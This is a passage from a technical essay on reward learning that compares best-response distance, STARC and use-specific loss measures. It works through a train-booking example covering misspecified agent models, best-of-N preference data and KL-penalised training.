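A small KL distance does guarantee a small best-response distance. If the KL divergence at one step is k, no action's probability differs between the two policies by more than δ = √(k/2). The estimate's top action has a probability of at least 1/|A| under pₜ, so its probability under p\* cannot be far below that of the truly best action. Since probabilities reveal reward gaps, the loss is at most

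(1/β) log((1 + |A|δ) / (1 − |A|δ))

as long as |A|δ is below 1. For small δ, this is about 2|A|δ/β.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that if the total KL distance is at most f(T), the best-response distance is of order f(T). Their argument gives only a weaker bound, of order √(T × f(T)), because an average divergence of f(T)/T per step allows a loss of order √(f(T)/T) at each of the T steps.

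No proof can improve this rate for all rewards at once. Suppose two options have true rewards that differ by 0.1, and the estimate swaps them. With β = 0.5, the KL distance over 10,000 steps is 12.5 and the best-response distance is 1,000. If the true rewards differ by only 0.01, the distances are 0.125 and 100. The ratio of the best-response distance to the KL distance grows from 80 to 800, and it keeps growing as the difference in rewards shrinks.

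For one fixed true reward, a bound of order f(T) on the total loss is correct. In the travel example, an estimate can put the wrong option first only if its KL divergence is at least 0.106. This can happen on at most f(T)/0.106 steps, and each adds at most 10 to the loss, so the total loss is at most about 95 × f(T). The constant multiplying f(T) depends on the reward and grows without limit as the two best options get closer in value.

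For a Boltzmann learner with one state, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some algorithm achieves a total KL distance of order β√(|A|T). For many states, they conjecture a total of order β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. With the corrected rate, the one-state conjecture would imply a best-response distance of order T^(3/4) instead of √T, so the average loss would still tend to zero.

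A weaker version of the single-state results already follows from their bound on reward errors. If no reward is off by more than e, the best-response loss is at most 2e and the KL divergence is at most 2βe. Both totals therefore grow more slowly than T after the learner has tried every action, as long as κₜ stays above a fixed value. The open question is whether an algorithm can avoid the dependence on rare actions.

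The conjecture also needs a condition on how fast the learner learns. If the learner's total error f(T) can grow faster than T^(3/4), two true rewards can be so close that the learner acts identically under both for all T steps, but far enough apart that any predictor exceeds the conjectured bound for one of them.

### When the model of the agent is wrong

The results for Boltzmann learners assume that the predictor knows how rewards lead to actions. Skalse and Abate examine what happens when an observer assumes the wrong model of the agent's behaviour. The observer looks for a reward that would produce the observed policy under the assumed model. Skalse and Abate call the assumed model ε-robust if, among other conditions, every reward the observer might find is within STARC distance ε of the true one.

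An error in the magnitude of β is harmless by this standard. If the observer assumes β = 1 when it is really 0.5, all estimated gaps are half as large as they should be, but the policy ordering is still correct. An error in the sign of β does matter. An agent with β = −0.5 and rewards (−10, −8, 0) makes the same choices as one with β = 0.5 and rewards (10, 8, 0), yet the STARC distance between these two rewards is 1. The observer can rule out the negative β only by assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer.

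Errors in the discount can do much more damage. Skalse and Abate prove that any such error, however small, can leave the inferred reward at a STARC distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, unless actions never affect the next state. This holds for Boltzmann behaviour, optimal behaviour and the variant with a bonus for randomness. Suppose the agent's discount is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.89. If some reward fits the behaviour under the observer's assumption, the same reward plus 0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s) fits equally well. For an agent with a discount of 0.9, this addition is harmless shaping minus 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 10,000 for having a ticket and 0 otherwise, every step that ends with a ticket carries a penalty of 100, which is ten times the reward for buying one in the two-state booking program.

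They prove the same for the transition dynamics. Suppose the direct train has a seat 90% of the time, but the observer assumes 89%. Adding 1,100 to the reward for success and subtracting 8,900 from the reward for failure leaves the average reward of an attempt unchanged at 89%. At 90%, it raises that average by 100.

Both examples require enormous rewards that cancel almost exactly. With a potential of 10 instead of 10,000, the penalty for having a ticket would be only 0.1. The theorems cover every reward that fits, including ones that no reasonable algorithm would return. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of the negative results, but the restricted set has to contain the true reward. The theorems still show that a good fit to behaviour cannot by itself guarantee a good reward when the discount or the dynamics are slightly wrong.

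A third result is that two very different rewards can produce nearly the same policy in any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model. With β = 0.5, the rewards (0.1, 0.08, 0) and (−0.1, −0.08, 0) both lead to almost random choices, and no action's probability differs by more than about 0.02. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 1, so a little noise in the data could lead an observer to infer the opposite of the true reward. Requiring reward vectors to have a minimum length doesn't prevent this, because adding a large constant to every entry makes a vector longer without changing the policy. The risk is greatest when the agent is nearly indifferent between the options. At the scale of the original travel rewards, the choice probabilities differ enough that a miscount of two in a thousand barely matters.

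Treating a no-regret learner as a Boltzmann agent also causes errors. In the successive-elimination example with 100,000 steps, the learner takes the direct train about 97,600 times, takes the slower train about 2,300 times and books nothing about 92 times. The averaging estimator would place the slower train 46% of the way from the worst option to the best, instead of 80%. Its STARC distance from the true reward is about 0.19, almost the same as for Estimate B. The error increases with a longer record, because the direct train's count grows much faster than the other two. The estimate then approaches the policy ordering of (1, 0, 0), at a distance of 0.416 from the true reward. Both gaps could still be recovered from the times at which the learner dropped each option.

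## When knowing the best action is not enough in deployment

Abdel Sadek and colleagues comment that identifying only the best action "might not be very useful in practice". They support the comment with one example: people may want a reward that still leads to good behaviour when a system optimises it in a different environment. Spelled out, the argument against relying on the best-response distance has three premises:

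1. Deployed systems often have different options from those they had in training, or they optimise their reward only partly.
2. Their behaviour then depends on how the reward ranks the options below the best one.
3. The best-response distance contains no information about that ranking.

If all three hold, an estimate can have a best-response distance of zero and still cause large losses in deployment. As a test, the table gives the average true reward an agent earns in the travel example when it acts on each reward function.

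| Reward the agent acts on | Takes the best of all three | Direct train cancelled | Soft choice, β = 0.5 | Better of two random options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward: (10, 8, 0) | 10 | 8 | 9.42 | 9.33 |
| Estimate B: (8, 10, 0) | 8 | 8 | 8.50 | 8.67 |
| Estimate A: (10, 0, 8) | 10 | 0 | 7.31 | 6.67 |
| (10, 1, 0) | 10 | 8 | 9.91 | 9.33 |

Estimate A is the better of the two only in the first column, which the best-response distance measures. The estimate in the last row ranks the three options correctly but gives the slower train far too little reward.

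### Why an estimate may be right only about the top

The argument would be of little interest if estimates like A were rare. One reason to expect them is that people's behaviour reveals least about the options they avoid. Comparison data can have the same gap, as the analysis by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, helps to explain. Many reward models learn from data of this kind: a language model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs that response with one of the others. Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that are no better than y, and F⁻(y) the share that are strictly worse. The chance that y is the best of N is

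F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

If each of the three travel options is equally likely to be drawn, the slower train is the best of ten draws with probability (2/3)¹⁰ − (1/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. The data can include a comparison between the slower train and not booking only in those cases. In nearly all the others, the direct train is the best option drawn, and Estimate A fits every one of those results.

According to Pukdee and colleagues, a larger N widens the margin between the two responses in a pair, which makes each label more informative, but it leaves few comparisons among middling responses. They recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are cheap. They also advise developers to choose the distribution of candidates to suit the comparisons that will matter in use. A developer who expects cancellations should therefore collect some comparisons that leave out the direct train.

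### A cancelled train

Suppose the operator cancels the direct train, so the program can only book the slower one or nothing. An agent acting on Estimate A books nothing, because A gives 8 to not booking and 0 to the slower train. It loses the 8 that the slower train would have earned. An agent acting on Estimate B books the slower train and loses nothing.

Which estimate is better to act on depends on how often the operator cancels the direct train. Acting on Estimate A loses 8 on each day with a cancellation, while acting on Estimate B loses 2 on every other day. If cancellations happen on a share q of days, the average losses are 8q for A and 2(1 − q) for B, which are equal at q = 0.2. Over 1,000 bookings with 50 cancellations, A loses 400 and B loses 1,900. The best-response distance therefore picks the better estimate unless cancellations are common or missing a trip has a very low reward.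 If the reward for not travelling were −100 instead of 0, A would lose 108 on each cancellation, and the break-even rate would fall to about 2%.

The ranking below the top option matters only when a change removes that option or makes it worse. If the operator cancels the slower train instead, agents acting on either estimate still book the direct train.

The best-response distance can register lower-ranked options, but only those that training required. If cancellations already happen in training and the program can see them, "direct train cancelled" is one of the states over which the distance averages. With cancellations on 1% of training days, Estimate A is at distance 0.08 instead of 0. Because the distance weights each fallback by how often training required it, 0.08 is a poor forecast for a month of strikes, when cancellations on 30% of days would raise the average loss to 2.4.

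A distance that compares whole policy orderings does better here because removing some policies doesn't change the order of the rest. Cancelling a train shrinks the set of available policies but leaves the expected return of each remaining policy unchanged. The guarantee of a sound distance also still holds. Let π₁ be the truly best remaining policy, and π₂ the remaining policy that is best under the learned reward. Then J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), which is the only condition the soundness inequality places on the two policies.

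The reverse also holds. If the agent can choose only between two policies, with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), then optimising the learned reward will lead it to choose π₂, or may do so if the two are tied. This is true for any such pair, so worst-case regret equals the best-response distance under the least favourable restriction of the agent's choices. For Estimate A, that restriction leaves only two policies: booking nothing, or taking the direct train 80% of the time and the slower one otherwise. Nobody is likely to face exactly that choice, but an ordinary cancellation already causes a loss of 8, out of a maximum of 9.6.

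Real deployments do add such restrictions. In their work on generalising an expert's behaviour, Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a robot that learns from demonstrations in a simulator and then has to work in the real world, where it may face extra constraints. They model a constraint as a budget, so the robot may use only policies whose expected cost stays below a limit. As long as the dynamics stay the same, the budget only removes policies, so a correct policy ordering remains correct.

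### Soft choices and penalised training

The soft choices in the table follow the Boltzmann policy, so even an agent that acts on the true reward earns 9.42 instead of 10. Errors in the estimates lower that by another 0.92 under B and 2.10 under A.

Estimate A overtakes B when the agent takes its first choice about five times as often as its second, at a β of about 0.80. An agent that makes few mistakes is close enough to fully optimising that the best-response distance ranks these two estimates correctly.

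The penalised training of language models leads to soft choices by design. The penalty is usually a weight λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, or base model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse the policy that is optimal under this penalty:

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

Here r(y) is the learned reward of response y. If the base model picks each travel option equally often and λ = 2, this is the soft choice with β = 0.5.

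A real base model does not pick all responses equally often, which can make this problem worse. Suppose the base model chooses the direct train 10% of the time and each of the other options 45% of the time, earning 4.6 on average before training. Penalised training with λ = 2 raises this average to 8.65 when training on the true reward and to 8.10 when training on Estimate B. Training on Estimate A lowers it to 3.81, even though A correctly identifies the best option, because the base model proposes the direct train too rarely and training on A moves most of the remaining probability to the worst option.

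Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a formula that explains such results. Training on a learned reward r changes the average true reward r\* by

Cov( r\*, exp(r/λ) / E[exp(r/λ)] )

where both the covariance and the average are over the base model's responses. Every response that the base model produces contributes to this covariance. When λ is small, the exponential concentrates nearly all the weight on the responses with the highest learned reward, and the best-response distance becomes a good guide. When λ is large, the exponential is almost a straight line, and the formula reduces to Cov(r\*, r)/λ.

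When the base model picks each travel option equally often, this limit is directly linked to STARC, because the covariance is then proportional to the dot product of the two canonical rewards. The canonical forms of the true reward and both estimates have the same length, so the gain from training on an estimate, as a share of the gain from training on the true reward, approaches the cosine of the angle between that estimate's canonical form and the true reward's. In terms of the STARC distance d, this cosine is 1 − 2d², which is 93% for Estimate B and −14% for Estimate A. At λ = 10, for example, training on the true reward raises the average from 6 to 7.57 and training on B raises it to 7.40, while training on A lowers it to 5.92, slightly worse than choosing at random.

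These formulas describe an ideal optimiser. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared them with actual training on two tasks, answering safely and summarising Reddit posts. PPO and another reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, gained much less learned reward than the optimal policy would at the same KL divergence. The exact figures above therefore don't predict the results of real training, which is even farther from full optimisation than the ideal optimiser is.

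The guarantee for sound distances also covers penalised training, provided that one compares policies within the same limit on KL divergence from the base model. The optimal policy under the penalty earns the most learned reward among all policies that are no farther from the base model in KL divergence. A limit on KL divergence restricts the set of policies, just as a cancelled train does. In the travel example with equal base probabilities, the true reward and both estimates lead to policies at the same KL divergence, so the losses of 0.92 and 2.10 are best-response distances within that smaller set.

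### The better of two, and the best of N

In the last column of the table, the agent chooses between two randomly selected options, with each of the three pairs equally likely, and takes the one with the higher learned reward. With estimate A, the agent chooses wrongly only between the slower train and not booking. It then loses 8 units of true reward, or 2.67 on average over the three pairs. With estimate B, it chooses wrongly only between the two trains and loses 2 units, or 0.67 on average.

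Best-of-N sampling works in a similar way. A language model writes N responses, and the system returns the one with the highest learned reward. Unlike in the table, the same response can appear more than once. If each draw is equally likely to be any of the three travel options, Estimate B is better for N = 2, 3 and 4. Estimate A is better from N = 5 because larger samples are more likely to include the direct train.

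This rapid recovery depends on having only three options. A language model can write so many different responses that a sample will almost never include the single best one, so knowing only which response is best would be useless. With N = 16, half of the returned responses rank below the top 4% of what the model writes, as judged by the reward that selects them. But best-of-N doesn't need the whole ordering either, only a reward that is accurate over the upper part of the range. All 16 responses fall in the lower half of the distribution only once in about 65,000 attempts, so the order within that half hardly ever affects the result.

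Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested best-of-N on their two tasks with N up to 10,000. At every value of N they tried, it earned close to the highest learned reward possible for its KL divergence. It came much closer than PPO or GRPO to the behaviour that the formula for penalised training describes.

### False alarms

The case against the best-response distance fails when nothing changes after training and the agent fully optimises. A program that chooses among the same three options every day loses nothing by acting on Estimate A. Estimate A's STARC distance of 0.756 would be a false alarm, and a developer who replaced A with B because of it would lose 2 on every booking. The developer may also pay for data on options that the program will never take.

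The estimate (10, 1, 0) shows that a distance over whole policy orderings can wrongly suggest that an estimate will perform badly, even when deployment differs from training. Its STARC distance from the true reward is 0.374, about twice that of Estimate B, yet it does at least as well as B in every column of the table. Under soft choice it does better than the true reward, because its larger gap makes the agent take the direct train more often. Cancellations and best-of-N sampling require only that the estimate rank single options correctly, which (10, 1, 0) does, but its STARC distance also depends on how it ranks gambles.

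When outcomes are uncertain, the program has to compare gambles. Suppose it can make one attempt at the direct train, with a one-in-five chance of a seat, and will have no ticket if the attempt fails. Under the true reward, the attempt is worth 2 on average and the slower train is worth 8. Under (10, 1, 0), the attempt is still worth 2 but the slower train is worth only 1, so the program makes the attempt and gets 6 less on average than if it had booked the slower train. A program using Estimate B books the slower train and loses nothing.

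Comparison data can fail to reveal these gaps. Pukdee and colleagues work out what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns when the preferred response is the best of N and the rejected one is an independent draw. With unlimited data, the reward for a response is the logarithm of a ratio, plus a constant. The ratio is the probability that the response is the best of N divided by its probability of coming up in a single draw. This reward ranks single responses correctly, but the gaps between rewards depend only on N and on how often each response comes up. With three equally likely options and N = 2, the middle option always lies 68% of the way from the worst to the best, whether the slower train is really worth 8 or 1. Such a reward is safe for choosing among outcomes that are certain, but may fail when the agent has to weigh a risk.

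### When the dynamics change

Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted a reward that still works in a different environment. Ordering all policies correctly in the training environment is not enough for this, because some rewards that had no effect there can matter under new transition dynamics.

An agent makes a single choice between action a, which gives a reward of 1, and an alternative, which gives 0.5. In training, a never leads to state s₂. Two reward functions are identical except that the first gives 0 for reaching s₂ and the second gives −100. The STARC distance between them is zero because no policy ever reaches s₂ in training. In deployment, a leads to s₂ one time in ten. Its expected reward is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 under the first function, so a is still the better choice, but 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 under the second, so the alternative is better.

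If the penalty of −100 is real and the learned reward leaves it out, the agent loses 9.6 on average. If the learned reward includes the penalty but it is not real, the agent avoids action a for no reason and loses 0.4. The STARC distance between the two rewards in the new environment is 1, the maximum, because with only two actions they now rank all policies in opposite orders.

This objection also applies to the best-response distance, which is zero in training and rises to 9.6 in deployment when the penalty is real. Both distances compare rewards only in the environment where the evaluator computes them. If the evaluator knows the new dynamics, recomputing either distance will reveal the problem. EPIC, which does not depend on the environment, would show the difference from the start. But a learned reward for a transition that never occurred in training is a guess, and computing a distance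 does not make it more reliable.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' strongest measures do not remove the difficulty either. With many states, their predictor estimates action values, which already include the effects of the training dynamics. In the example, the action values in training are 1 and 0.5 under both rewards, so a perfect estimate fits both rewards. Their model avoids this case by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Someone who knows the training dynamics can then calculate the rewards from the action values and plan again under the new dynamics. If the reward also depends on where an action leads, this calculation recovers only the reward's average over next states.

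Lazzati and Metelli review methods that try to get around the problem by combining demonstrations from several environments, or by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Demonstrations in an environment where action *a* sometimes slips would show whether the expert avoids it. The assumption about states helps less here because it doesn't determine the reward for a state that nobody has visited.

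### Which situations the distance should count

Another objection is that the L2 norm weights all states equally, so two rewards can be close in STARC distance and still disagree in the states that an optimiser seeks out.

One defence of weighting states equally is that it tests generalisation, because a small distance then requires agreement in most situations, not only those the current policy meets. This defence is reasonable when all the states are plausible and the future policy is unknown. It is weaker in a large environment, where an error confined to a few states barely affects the average. Weighting states by how often the current policy visits them has the opposite defect, because it can give too little weight to states that the policy will visit more often after optimisation.

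Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a bound that illustrates the difficulty. If rewards are bounded, the loss from penalised training on the learned reward instead of the true one is at most

C × (standard deviation of the true reward) × (root-mean-square error of the learned reward)

where both quantities are averages over the base model's responses and C depends on λ. Take again a response that the base model writes once in ten thousand times and whose learned reward is 10 points above that of all others. If the response is terrible, with a true reward 10 points below the others, the root-mean-square error is still only 0.2.

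| Penalty weight λ | Share of terrible responses after training | Average true loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07% | 0.007 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 69% | 6.9 |

The learned reward has the same error in every row. At λ = 1, the bound holds only if the constant C is more than 340, so a small average error guarantees little unless the penalty is strong.

Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough expected error on the training distribution guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a learned reward meets that level and still leads to a policy with high regret. They find that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for leaving the starting policy. These results fit the table, since the error required for the guarantee may be far smaller than anyone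 can measure.

These results count against any distance that averages errors, whatever it compares. They do not weaken the case for looking beyond the best action, because a best-response test could also miss the same rare response if the evaluator's optimiser failed to find it.

### Letting the use decide

Lazzati and Metelli argue that the measure of error should depend on the intended use, and they define a separate loss for each use. Here R₁ is the true reward and J₁ is its expected return, while R₂ is the learned reward and J₂ is its expected return.

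| Use of the learned reward | Loss | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a known environment | max J₁ − J₁(π₂), where π₂ is the worst of the policies optimal for R₂ | 0 | 2 |
| Greedy choice | Average over states of R₁(best action) − R₁(action that R₂ ranks first) | 0 | 2 |
| Comparing policies | Largest difference between J₁(π) and J₂(π) for any policy π | 8 | 2 |
| Scoring single trajectories | Largest difference between the two total rewards of any trajectory | 8 | 2 |
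| Learning the reward itself | L2 distance | 11.3 | 2.8 |

The loss for planning is the best-response distance. Unlike that distance, the loss for comparing policies is a pseudometric. It also limits how much an agent can lose when only some policies are available. If the learned reward gets no policy's return wrong by more than c, an agent that uses it to pick the best policy from any set loses at most 2c. This limit is 4 for Estimate B. It is 16 for Estimate A, which is uninformative because the whole range of returns is smaller than that.

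Comparing policies in this way can also raise false alarms. Adding 5 to all three travel rewards doesn't change any choice among the trips, but it produces a loss of 5. The loss is appropriate for someone who needs the returns themselves, for example to decide whether a trip is worth its price, but not for someone who only needs to choose among trips.

A greedy agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores what follows, so it can choose differently from a planning agent when there is more than one decision. For the booking program that can try again after a failed attempt, an attempt at the direct train earns 9 on average and the slower train earns 8. Shaping with a potential of −20 for "no ticket" and 0 after booking changes these immediate rewards to 27.2 and 28. The policy ordering stays the same, so the STARC distance and the best-response distance are both zero.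 But a greedy agent switches from the direct train to the slower one, which earns 1 less in the original immediate reward. Complete agreement on the policy ordering therefore does not guarantee that an agent that does not plan will choose the same action.

The approach also covers deployments that differ from training, as long as someone can describe the difference. Lazzati and Metelli define the loss for planning under new dynamics as the true reward lost in the new environment, and define a similar loss for planning under a cost limit. On a day when the direct train is cancelled, the loss is 8 for Estimate A and 0 for Estimate B. If the evaluator knows how often cancellations happen, they can average the loss over normal and cancelled days, and the two estimates have equal average loss at the break-even rate of 20%. If the evaluator knows only which situations are possible, they can use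 the worst-case loss, which is 8 for A and 2 for B.

This advice is much weaker when nobody can list the possible uses. A developer may train one reward model and use it to select responses, train several policies and monitor them after release. In that case, a sound distance over whole policy orderings is a reasonable choice because it covers every restriction of the agent's choices in the environment where the developer computes it. However, it has a higher rate of false alarms, and its guarantee doesn't extend to new dynamics.

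Defining the loss by its use also lets us ask whether the available evidence is sufficient for that use. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest worst-case loss that any decision can guarantee the *uninformativeness* of the evidence. Suppose we know only that the direct train is among the best options and that every reward lies between 0 and 10. For a normal day the uninformativeness is 0, because booking the direct train loses nothing whatever the other rewards are. For a day when the direct train is cancelled it is 5. The slower train could be worth 10 and not booking 0, or the reverse, so the safest policy is to toss a coin between them, which loses 5 on average in either case.

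In their work on generalising behaviour, Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they handle such a gap. Many methods pick any reward that fits the evidence and optimise it, which works only if that reward happens to be right. If the program picks Estimate A, it books nothing. Other methods guard against the worst reward that fits, which can be overly cautious and hard to compute, and in this example leads to the coin toss. Others average over all the rewards that fit. If a traveller who knows what they want took the slower train after a cancellation on even one day, the uninformativeness would fall from 5 to 0.
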